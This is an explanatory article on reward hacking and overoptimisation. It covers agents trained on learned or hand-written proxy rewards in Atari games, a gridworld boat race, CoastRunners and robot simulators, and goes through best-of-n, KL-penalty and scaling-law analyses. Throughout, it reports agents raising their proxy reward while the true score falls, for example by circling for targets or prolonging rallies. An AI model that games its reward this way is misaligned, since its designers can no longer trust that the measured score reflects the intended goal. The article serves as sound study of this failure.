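# How game-playing agents drift from the true outcome when optimised against a learned reward

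## Learned rewards, true scores and why games are used to compare them

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained an agent to play Hero, an Atari game about rescuing trapped miners, without showing it the score. The agent instead received points from a neural network that estimated, moment by moment, how well it was playing. As training went on, the agent found behaviour that earned more points from the network, while the game's own score, which the researchers kept recording, plummeted.

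An agent of this kind trains on a proxy reward, which stands in for what its designers want. The true return measures what they want, which in a game is a score, a win or a completed task. Overoptimisation begins when the agent keeps increasing the proxy reward after the true return has stopped improving. If the true return then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising, the size of the fall from the peak is called the Goodhart drop. Behaviour that raises the proxy reward while lowering the true return is called reward hacking.

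### Reinforcement learning in a small boat race

The boat race, a test environment from a 2017 collection called AI Safety Gridworlds, is small enough to work through by hand. Eight squares form a ring around a wall, and the four that aren't corners have arrows pointing clockwise. A boat on one of the squares can move up, down, left or right.

The program that steers the boat is the agent. The state is the game's current situation, here the boat's position, and an action is one of the four moves. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. The agent observes the whole board in the boat race, but only the last few frames of the screen in an Atari game. It receives a reward, a single number, after every action. In the version in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), each step subtracts 1 point, and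 entering an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow adds 3.

The return is the total reward over an episode, which here lasts at most 200 steps. Most algorithms discount it, so that later rewards count for less. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the quantity that the agent tries to maximise as the expected value of

r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The boat race agents had γ = 0.9, so a reward ten moves away counted for about a third of its face value.

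Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with a high return. The agent starts out moving more or less at random, with nobody telling it which moves are right, and the algorithm keeps shifting the policy towards actions that led to more reward.

The 3-point tiles are a proxy reward. The designers want the boat to go round the track, and the environment measures this with a separate tally that the agent never sees. The tally rises by one with each clockwise move and falls by one with each counter-clockwise move. Starting from a corner, one policy circles the track, earning 3 − 1 = 2 points each time it enters an arrow tile and −1 each time it moves on to a corner. Another policy moves back and forth between the corner and an arrow tile, earning the same rewards. After 200 steps, both have 100 points (ignoring discounting), but the circling boat has 200 on the hidden tally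 and the other has 0. The proxy reward therefore does not favour the policy the designers want. All ten of the networks trained in 2026 still learned to circle, so agents do not always exploit a loophole in the reward.

### Fitting a reward model to pairs of clips

For many tasks, nobody can write down even a rule as rough as 3 points per arrow. A neural network can instead learn the reward from people's judgements. This network is called a reward model, and it serves as a proxy reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) described the method that the Hero experiment built on. The agent plays and improves its policy against the current reward model. Meanwhile, the system picks pairs of one- to two-second clips from that play and shows them to a person, who chooses the better clip, calls a tie or says the two can't be compared. The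 reward model trains on the judgements collected so far, and the agent continues with the updated version. For the Atari games, the contractors had to play for five minutes before judging, and then pick the clip "in which better things happen".

Christiano and colleagues report that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Comparing outcomes also makes the judge's job easier because, as Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, someone who only evaluates results need not know which joystick movement produced them. The reinforcement learning algorithm has to work that out.

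To get from choices to numbers, the method uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952 that resembles the Elo ratings in chess. Let R(A) be the sum of the reward model's outputs over clip A, and R(B) the sum over clip B. The predicted probability that the person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

Suppose the sums are 2 and 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, and the probability is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 0.73. Training sets this prediction against the person's actual choice by means of the cross-entropy loss:

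loss = −[μ(A) log P(A over B) + μ(B) log P(B over A)]

Here μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0 if the person chose A, the values are swapped if the person chose B, and both are 0.5 for a tie. With the sums at 2 and 1, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31, for a choice of A and −log 0.27, about 1.31, for a choice of B. The algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total loss, so the unexpected choice has about 2.7 times as strong an effect on the difference between the two sums as the expected one.

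The probability depends only on that difference, so sums of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73. Liu and colleagues note that pairwise comparisons can identify only differences between rewards. A single label also doesn't record how much better the winning clip was. In an example from Ibarz and colleagues, 10 points against 11 produces the same label as 10 against 100. The model can learn how far apart the rewards are only if its training data happens to include other pairs that link them through values in between.

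People also make mistakes, even when one clip is plainly better. Both Atari projects therefore assume that a tenth of the answers are random. This changes the 0.73 to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or about 0.71. It also keeps every prediction between 0.05 and 0.95, so a single badly wrong label cannot ruin the fit.

Both projects also used a synthetic oracle instead of a human judge. The oracle is a program that labels each pair of clips from the game's real score. The clip with more points wins, and clips with equal points tie. The oracle takes almost no time or money to use, so researchers can repeat an experiment many times, and its labels always match the score.

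### Goodhart's law and three sources of error

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern is liable to break down once somebody tries to use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the remark and treats Goodhart's law as an effect that amplifies mistakes in how a goal is specified. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised it. Most people now know it as the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

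In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) give a sharper version of the law. They take it to predict that optimising an imperfect proxy beyond some critical point lowers performance on the true objective. One can check this by graphing true performance as optimisation increases and looking for a peak. The pattern is a tendency, which they found often, but not always, across a wide range of environments and reward functions.

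When a reward model is an imperfect proxy, the fault can lie in any of three places, and the remedies differ.

The labels may misstate the goal. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a trap-filled pyramid, the human judges in the Ibarz experiments marked down clips in which the character died. The game's score has no such penalty, and the agent trained on those judgements became passive. In Pong and Breakout the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain reward by missing the ball and then making an easy hit on the restart. A reward model that fits such labels perfectly also reproduces their mistake, and more labels from the same judges will not help. Random errors are a milder problem. Between 5 and 10 percent of the human labels were wrong, which made little difference in most of the games but did real harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

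A second possibility is that the labels are sound but the model, which has only a few thousand pairs to learn from, fits them poorly. A poor fit does not always stop the agent from learning. In the driving game Enduro, the model's loss was more than four times the lowest value the labels allowed, because the score depends on the car's speed and the oracle distinguished between clips whose scores differed by a single point. The model missed these small differences but detected crashes, and the agent learned to drive well.

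The agent may also reach situations that the labels never covered, a problem called distribution shift. Machine learning models generally give meaningful predictions only on inputs like the ones they trained on, but Leike and colleagues stress that a reward model must also be right about states the agent has not yet visited, so that it can draw the agent towards the good ones and keep it away from the bad. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels for Pong at the start of training, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model in the Hero run was also frozen, meaning that it got no new labels while the agent trained on it. *Embedded Agency* calls the general pattern extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes beyond the range where the proxy and the goal went together. It describes this as harder to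 anticipate than an ordinary imperfect correlation, because behaviour can change suddenly.

A theorem in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) separates the sources of error in a similar way. It bounds how far an agent's performance can fall short of that of a person who steps in to correct it. One term in the bound measures the mismatch between the states the agent visits and the states in the preference data. Another measures the quality of the labels. The remaining term concerns how closely the policy fits the preferences, so the misfit is in the policy rather than in the reward model, as it was above. Coverage and label quality are still separate terms, and a training method can improve one without changing the other.

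### A hand-written proxy: CoastRunners

Proxy rewards went wrong in games before anyone learned them from clips. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known case, which involved the motorboat racing game CoastRunners. Players understand that the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the others. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. The researchers assumed the score would reflect finishing the race and used it as the reward.

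The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and did not finish the course, but its score was on average 20 percent higher than human players' scores.

DeepMind (2020) explains the case in terms of reward shaping, which gives an agent points on the way to a goal so that it can start learning before it first gets there. Shaping is safe if it is potential-based, meaning that each state has a fixed number, its potential, and each move earns the change in potential. Discounting aside, any loop that returns to its starting point then earns nothing. But the targets in the lagoon gave points again on every lap, just as an arrow tile in the grid world gives points again each time the boat backs off and returns. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna,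 Lu and colleagues, 2026) observes that the agent would probably not have learned to circle forever if the targets had been in slightly different places or there had been no lagoon.

A learned proxy is harder to inspect than the CoastRunners rule. Anyone can read that rule, and a person who knew that the targets come back could have found the loophole with pencil and paper. The errors of a reward model lie in the weights of a network, where there is no comparable rule to read. OpenAI warned in its post that a neural network in the reward process might have regions of high reward that correspond to no reasonable goal. But a reward model can improve. In the same post, OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have been enough to stop the boat from going in circles, whereas the points for targets would have stayed the same however long the agent circled.

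A hand-written reward can be combined with a learned one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the hand-written reward and adds a correction, learned from people's preferences, to the reward for particular moves. A few corrections may be enough. In the grid-world boat race, a penalty of 3 for backing off an arrow tile would turn the shuffling policy's gain of 1 point per round trip into a loss of 2, without changing the circling boat's reward. On a set of reward hacking benchmarks, the method needed substantially fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch.

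### Why the test bed is a game

Games differ from other simulations in having a score or a winner, which researchers can withhold from the agent. They also take little compute to simulate and often run faster than real time, as Dharna and colleagues say, but plenty of other simulations share those advantages. In the Atari experiments, both teams painted the score area of the screen black. Christiano and colleagues also covered the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. Neither team told the agent when it had lost a life or when a game had ended, because it could learn a good deal about the task from those signals.

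The hidden score has two uses. First, the synthetic oracle uses it to label pairs of clips. Ibarz and colleagues used at most 6,800 of these comparisons in a run, each between two 25-step clips, so the labels covered at most 340,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, or less than 1 percent. Second, the score measures how well the agent plays over the rest of its experience. If the score and the proxy reward are both low, reinforcement learning has failed to find behaviour that the reward model rates highly. If the score is low but the proxy reward is high, the problem is the learned reward. Running the same game once with human judges and once with the oracle shows how much of that problem comes from the labels.

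A known result also shows whether odd behaviour is a fault. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that was so unconventional that some Go players thought the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game. Leike and colleagues compare it with the exploits that agents find in faulty rewards and simulators, and describe the problem as getting moves like this without the exploits. Both look like something no human would do. In Go we can distinguish them by seeing who wins, but Leike and colleagues say that most tasks outside games have no such ready-made measure.

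A synthetic oracle never misjudges a clip the way a person does, so experiments that rely on one leave out most labelling problems. It can also introduce problems of its own. Ibarz and colleagues hid the ends of games from the agent and had the oracle apply a small penalty in their place. In Seaquest, where the player's submarine must surface for air, the penalty was too small. The agents never learned to surface, because staying down gave them more time to shoot, which more than made up for the penalty.

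A more fundamental problem is that the score itself may be a poor measure of good play, as it was in CoastRunners and in NetHack, where agents piled up points on the early levels without trying to finish the game. The human judges' labels for Montezuma's Revenge misstated the goal if the goal is the Atari score, but most players would agree with the judges that dying is bad. This problem hardly arises in chess and Go, because the rules define winning and the designers want the agent to win. In an arcade game, a falling score shows only that the agent is collecting fewer points. Someone has to watch it play to find out whether it has got worse at the game.

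## Why stronger optimisation makes small reward errors matter

The reward model in the Hero run was frozen, so it had the same errors at the end of training as at the start. But optimisation moved the agent towards behaviour that the model scored too highly. This effect doesn't depend on neural networks or games, and it can be measured with a much simpler optimiser.

### Picking the best of n candidates

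Best-of-n selection draws n candidates at random, which could be moves, plans or whole policies, and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Suppose the candidates' true quality follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy reward is the true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution.

With 10 candidates, the winner's proxy reward averages about 2.2 and its true quality about 1.1. With 100 candidates the averages are 3.5 and 1.8, and with 1,000 they are 4.6 and 2.3. The winner tends to be a good candidate with an error that raises its proxy reward. Quality and error vary equally here, so each contributes half of the winner's proxy reward on average. The proxy therefore overstates the winner's quality by an average of 1.1 points with 10 candidates and 2.3 with 1,000, even though errors across all candidates are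 no larger.

The true quality keeps rising all the same. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the general rule. If quality and error are independent and normal, both with mean zero, then

expected quality = proxy reward × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

If the error had three times the variance of the quality, the fraction would be a quarter instead of a half, and a larger n would still help. Noise like this makes selection less effective but never makes more selection harmful, so it can't explain a Goodhart drop.

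### Adding a rare exploit

Now suppose one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit, with a proxy reward of 10 and a true quality of −5. The other candidates are unchanged.

| n | Proxy, noise only | Truth, noise only | Chance of an exploit | Proxy, with exploit | Truth, with exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1% | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 4% | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 10% | 4.2 | 1.1 |
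| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 63% | 8.0 | −2.3 |

The expected truth peaks at around n = 40 and then falls, while the proxy keeps rising. When n is small, an exploit is rarely drawn, and a few extra candidates improve the best ordinary one quite a lot. Between n = 40 and n = 100, the best ordinary candidate improves by only about 0.25, while the chance of drawing an exploit rises by 5.6 percentage points. An exploit replaces a candidate worth about 1.5 with one worth −5, so the added risk lowers the expected truth by about 0.37, which is more than the improvement raises it.

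With plain noise, candidates with a higher proxy reward are better on average, however high the rewards go. With the exploit, this pattern fails at a proxy reward of 10, where almost every candidate is terrible. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) analyses a gradual form of selection that gives each candidate a weight that grows exponentially with its proxy reward. It proves that, as selection gets stronger, the expected true outcome improves exactly as long as the proxy reward and true outcome are positively correlated under the current weights. The correlation in the original population therefore matters only at the start.

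The exploit is also very hard to find by testing the proxy on random pairs. The proxy puts 75 percent of pairs of ordinary candidates in the right order. Only one pair in 500 contains the exploit, so including those pairs lowers the figure to about 74.9 percent. A test on several thousand comparisons could easily miss the difference.

A single random candidate is safe here, since the exploit lowers its expected quality by only 0.005. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a similar result for an agent that knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest proxy reward. Under their conditions, random behaviour is harmless, a capable agent does great damage, and the right limit on its capabilities gives valuable results. Without such a limit, the designer could avoid the damage only by supplying an impractically large amount of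 information about the true reward. However, they assume that aimless behaviour does much better than the pursuit of an arbitrary goal. That may be true of a robot lying on the floor of a house, but it doesn't fit most arcade games, where aimless play scores close to the minimum.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

The normal distribution has light tails, so extreme values are very rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding a threshold falls more slowly than any exponential as the threshold rises. For example, in Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, doubling a high threshold reduces the chance of exceeding it only about eightfold.

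When a proxy reward is very high, the tails of the quality and error distributions determine how much of it is likely to come from each. Suppose a candidate's proxy reward is 10. If quality and error are both standard normal, an even split of 5 and 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a quality of 0 and an error of 10. If the error instead follows the t distribution, a quality of 0 and an error of 10 is about 20,000 times as likely as the even split. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about expected quality as the proxy reward selected for rises without limit, assuming that quality and error are independent. If the errors are sufficiently light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, expected quality also rises without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the tail of quality is light enough by comparison, expected quality returns to the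 average of the unselected population.

A common safeguard is to keep the agent close to a reference policy, a trusted starting point such as a policy that imitates people. The measure of closeness is usually the KL divergence. For distributions P and Q it is

KL(P, Q) = sum over outcomes x of P(x) log[P(x) / Q(x)]

In the form that Liu and colleagues describe, the agent maximises its expected proxy reward minus a constant τ times its KL divergence from the reference policy. This penalty is meant to stop the agent from drifting to places where the reward model is unreliable. KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms.

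Heavy tails undermine this because a rare change adds very little to the KL divergence. Suppose the reference policy's proxy reward follows the t distribution, so that it exceeds 1,000 in about one episode in a billion. A new policy raises this to one episode in 100 and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Its average proxy reward rises by about 15, while its KL divergence is only 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of a reward above a million to one episode in 100,000 gives the same increase with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. With a standard normal reward, an increase of 15 would require at least 112 nats. If the huge rewards come from errors unrelated to quality, the true return hardly changes.

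Kwa and colleagues use this construction to prove that, for any heavy-tailed proxy reward, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The proof covers settings in which every action has a fixed consequence and the return depends only on the final state, which includes text generation but excludes games with random events. It shows only that such policies exist. Whether training finds one depends on the algorithm, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both keep growing.

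They also looked for heavy tails in two reward models for language and found no clear ones. The rewards of 16,000 texts written by a chat model were roughly normally distributed. A search for token sequences with extreme rewards found some with high rewards, but they were so improbable that using the best of them 1 percent of the time would have required over 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. In Atari, researchers commonly clip each change in score to between −1 and 1, so the reward is bounded and can't have a heavy tail.

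Bounded rewards can still be exploited, however. The exploit in the table had a proxy reward of only 10, but it did damage because the error was large exactly where quality was low, so error and quality were not independent. Kwa and colleagues give a subtler example. Candidates within one point of average quality have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. The average error is zero at every level of quality, and the errors have light tails. Yet strong selection on the proxy reward picks mostly mediocre candidates with large positive errors, and the winner's expected quality stays within a point of the average. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a dependence between error and quality, not heavy tails, caused the declines that Gao and colleagues measured.

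### How an agent accumulates errors

Best-of-n selection chooses among existing candidates. In a game, an agent's actions also affect which situations it meets next, so it can move towards ones where its reward model is wrong and stay there.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write the expected return as a sum over all states s and actions a:

return = sum of R(s, a) × F(s, a)

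A policy's return is the sum of F(s, a)R(s, a) over all states and actions. R is the reward, and F is the occupancy measure, which counts how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Replacing R with the proxy reward's error gives the error in the proxy's return. An agent cannot change the reward model's error in any state, but it has a lot of control over F.

If a reward model overrates standing in one corner by 0.5 points per step, a player who crosses that corner for one step in every ten games gains an average of 0.05 undeserved points per game, while an agent that stands there for an entire 1,000-step game gains 500. Errors also tend to cancel for a player who moves around. If each state had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the total error over 1,000 different states would typically be about 16 points.

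In experiments by Bakshi and Bose, a simulated robot arm that had to open a drawer did something close to this. It began with a policy that imitated ten scripted demonstrations, opened the drawer every time and had an average true return of 898. A planner then tried to improve on that policy. At every step, it simulated 256 variations of the next 20 actions, averaged them with more weight on those with a high learned reward, and carried out the first action of the result. The planner predicted outcomes with the real simulator, so any loss relative to planning with the true reward came from the reward model.

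Hard search raised the return to 1,090 when it used the true reward. With a reward model fitted to 500 synthetic labels, it lowered the return to 504, and the drawer opened in 11 of 20 runs. With a model fitted to 300 labels from one of the researchers, the return fell to 216 and the drawer never opened. In recorded episodes, the arm guided by the synthetic-label model moved to a corner of the workspace that the training data did not cover and stayed there. When the human-label model guided the arm, it made its pulling motion about 10 centimetres short of the handle.

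The loss built up step by step. Bakshi and Bose split each episode's return into contributions from its individual steps and measured how much the planner gained or lost by weighting some plans over others. Over a drawer episode, this weighting gained 632 points with the true reward, but lost 151 with the reward learned from synthetic labels and 373 with the one learned from human labels.

The two reward models failed in different ways. With synthetic labels, the learned reward of the episodes the robot actually carried out rose as the true return fell, which is the usual pattern in overoptimisation. With human labels, both fell. Bakshi and Bose think the planner kept finding plans with high predicted reward, taking one step and then switching to another plan, so the robot never obtained the predicted reward. The reward model may therefore still be at fault when an episode ends with a low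 learned reward.

### Why a small training error can allow a large loss

Researchers usually judge a reward model by its error on data like its training data, but they care about regret, the difference between the true return of the best possible policy and that of the policy they end up with. Regret can be large even when the error is tiny.

Suppose a game consists of one choice between a left door worth 1 point, a right door worth 0 and a trapdoor worth −10. The players who supplied the data took the trapdoor once in 1,000 games. A reward model values both doors correctly but gives the trapdoor +2. It is wrong by 12 points in one game in 1,000, so its average error on the players' games is 0.012 points. An agent that maximises the learned reward takes the trapdoor every time, so its regret is 1 − (−10) = 11 points per game.

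The average error limits the damage if one also knows how far the agent's behaviour can move from the data. If the agent takes no action more than C times as often as the players did, the model's average error on the agent's actions is at most C times its average error on the players' actions. In this game C is 1,000, and 1,000 × 0.012 gives the 12 points by which the model misjudges the trapdoor. The agent would avoid the trapdoor if the model gave it less than 1 point, which any average training error below 0.011 ensures. But if players opened the trapdoor once in a million games, the error would have to be 1,000 times smaller. If they never opened it, no training error would be small enough. For rewards that are a weighted sum of known features, Bakshi and Bose give a bound in which the number of labels needed grows in proportion to a similar ratio, which compares how widely the planner's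 proposals and the labelled clips vary.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) shows that overoptimisation occurs even in the simplest case, where the reward model is a table with a separate reward for each option. The table is fitted to a limited number of comparisons by maximum likelihood, the principle behind the cross-entropy loss. Overoptimisation happens because, if an option appears in only one comparison and wins it, raising its reward always reduces the loss, even though one win is little evidence that the option is good.

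The robot experiments show equally large mismatches between how well a reward model does on labelled data and how well it does on the planner's proposals. The drawer model with 500 synthetic labels predicted 88 percent of held-out comparisons correctly, but among the plans the planner was choosing between, its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns. A reward model for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, did much worse on the labelled data, where its correlation with the true reward at each step was 0.08. Among the planner's proposals, the correlation was 0.66.

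The reward model trained on human labels for the drawer task was the most accurate of all on held-out pairs, at 97 percent, but search using it never opened the drawer. The researcher who labelled the 300 pairs could not decide 55 of them. When Bakshi and Bose instead ordered all 300 by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, but it opened the drawer in none when they kept only the decided pairs, also ordered by true return. A planner spends most of its effort choosing between similar plans, and the undecided pairs held the information about those choices.

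A reward model can score successes above failures and still reinforce the wrong behaviour. *CriticHack* (2026) describes a robot policy trained to open a drawer using a learned reward that scored camera images. Its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but it also learned to act on the wrong object. Successes and wrong-object attempts both scored higher than the poor attempts they replaced, so training made both more common. Checking that successes outscore failures would not reveal this problem, because it arises when the reward scores one kind of failure above another.

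### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies such that one has the higher proxy return and the other has the higher true return. Otherwise they are unhackable, and the proxy is safe even if imperfect, in the sense that raising the proxy return never lowers the true return.

They illustrate the idea with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable. The proxy omits the kitchen, but no choice of rooms earns more proxy reward than another while being worth less to the owner.

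That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic and the bedroom with probability 0.6 and otherwise does nothing, so its proxy return and true return are both 1.2. Another policy always cleans the attic and the kitchen, for a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 2. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

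Skalse and colleagues prove that this is nearly unavoidable. If a policy can set its action probabilities freely, an unhackable pair of rewards must either rank all policies identically or include a reward that gives every policy the same return. Returns are weighted sums of visits, and any other pair of rewards weights those visits differently enough that some small change in behaviour raises one return and lowers the other. The result still holds if we consider only policies with a nearly maximal proxy return, or only nearly deterministic policies.

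For a finite list of policies, by contrast, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent to it nor trivial, according to the 2022 theorem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the theorem was missing a condition and holds once we also require that the policies' occupancy measures do not all lie on one line. It also extends the impossibility result to learned simulators, where the error is in the predicted consequences of actions rather than in the reward. For these simulators, there is no such guarantee even with a finite list of policies.

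In these theorems, a proxy is hackable if a harmful change in policy exists, even if training would never make that change. The size of the error doesn't matter, so a proxy that misorders two policies by a thousandth of a point is as hackable as the CoastRunners score. The definition is also symmetric, so a policy with a high true return and a low proxy return makes a pair of rewards hackable, although an agent that maximises the proxy may never come across it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and suggest weighting each misordered pair of policies by how likely training is to encounter it. The theorems rule out one kind of guarantee, but we can only learn how much return an agent loses in practice by measuring it.

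### The measured curves

The best-known measurements come from language models. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models on comparisons of written answers, then optimised against them by best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label the training pairs and score the final results. The proxies were smaller, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

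They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. For best-of-n selection the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. With R(d) as the gain in gold score, these formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which is equivalent to choosing the best of about 150 candidates. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently and returns to the starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues note that the reinforcement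 learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* chose its best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and the formula then accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The paper interprets α as partly reflecting ordinary noise, which reduces the gain without reversing it, and attributes β mostly to answers unlike those in the training data. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Surprisingly, a larger policy did not overoptimise sooner, as policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

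The same distance d can reflect different amounts of effort under different optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection to reach a similar result, since a policy can change in many ways that affect neither reward. A bigger limitation is that the gold judge was itself a model, so the curves show how one network's scores drift from another's. The experiment did not test whether people would have agreed with the judge about the most heavily optimised answers.

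Later work found similar patterns, still in language. Some methods train a policy directly on comparisons and have no separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fits those too, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of training data. In their theory the best achievable gain grows roughly as

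√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once the data is the limiting factor, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million only raises the gain by a factor of about 1.4. In their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter judge and up to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gain followed √(log M) closely, although log M fitted almost as well in some settings. The theory models the whole process as choosing among independent normal draws with the help of comparisons, much like the first example in this section.

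No comparable study seems to have fitted such curves to a learned reward in a board or video game. Gao and colleagues wrote that confirmation in other settings would be extremely valuable, and a game's own score would remove the need for a gold model. The closest work is by Bakshi and Bose, whose robot simulators also provide a true return. They measured d between the planner's weighted choices and its unweighted proposals. Within each task, the change in true return lay near a curve of the form ad − bd², the same shape as for best-of-n selection, but the constants varied widely between tasks. For two simulated walking robots, the return peaked at a d of about 1.2 and 1.0. It fell from the start when a robot arm opened a drawer or slid a plate, and rose throughout when the arm opened a window. Even if game-playing agents follow the same formula, an amount of optimisation that is safe in one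 game may be far too much in another.

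## Atari agents trained on human comparisons

Two Atari projects, published in 2017 and 2018, recorded both the learned reward and the game's real score while agents trained. Neither project fitted curves to its results, as work on language models has, but the results show which errors an agent exploits and how well new labels correct them. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert credits the 2017 project with introducing the method the book is named after, which is now best known for its use in language models.

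### Playing, judging and fitting at the same time

Christiano and colleagues had the agent play, people judge its play and the reward model train at the same time, so the reward could change while the agent was learning from it. They therefore preferred policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly and had worked before with changing rewards.

Each Atari run began with 500 comparisons between clips of an untrained agent. The reward model trained on these first, because an agent following an untrained model might get stuck in a bad policy. The labelling rate then fell roughly in proportion to 5/(5 + T), where T is the number of frames so far in millions. It had halved by 5 million frames and fallen to a tenth by 45 million. The reward model used only the latest 3,000 labels, so that comparisons of new behaviour carried enough weight.

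To try to get more useful answers, the system also showed the person the pairs on which three reward models disagreed most. Each model was fitted to a different random sample of the labels, and all three predicted the answers for ten times as many pairs as the person would see. In some tasks this method worked worse than choosing pairs at random, and Ibarz and colleagues went back to random choice a year later.

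Contractors answered 5,500 queries for each of seven games, taking 3 to 5 seconds per query. Their labels usually worked about as well as the same number of synthetic ones, or slightly worse. In Enduro they worked better than the true score. An agent driving at random seldom overtakes another car, so the score alone gives it little to learn from, but the contractors also rewarded progress towards overtaking. In Q*bert, where the player changes the colour of blocks by hopping on them, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this is because short clips of the game are confusing to judge. Each game had only one run with human labels, so small differences in performance are weak evidence.

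### Collecting every label at the start

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered. In one version, the oracle supplied 5,000 labels, nearly as many as in a normal run, but gave them all at the beginning of training. This version therefore mainly lacked information about the agent's later behaviour.

The agents did poorly. Christiano and colleagues explain that the situations an agent visits change as it learns, so a reward model trained only on early labels captures only part of the true reward. The endless Pong rallies fit this explanation. A player who moves at random misses most balls and rarely gets one past the opponent, so early clips show many lost points and few won ones. An agent trained on them is rewarded for returning the ball but hardly at all for winning the point. It also gets no signal when a game ends, so prolonging a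 rally doesn't reduce its reward.

A player who never loses a point still does better than one who loses every point, so the Pong agents stalled at a mediocre score. This was a milder failure than the collapse in Hero.

### Nine games with an expert's demonstrations

A reward model learns only from labelled behaviour, and an agent that explores badly never produces the behaviour that matters. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. In 2018 Ibarz and colleagues therefore added demonstrations by an expert game tester, three to nine episodes per game. The agent learned to imitate these before it trained on the learned reward. The agent used deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the return from each possible action and the agent usually takes the one with the highest estimate.

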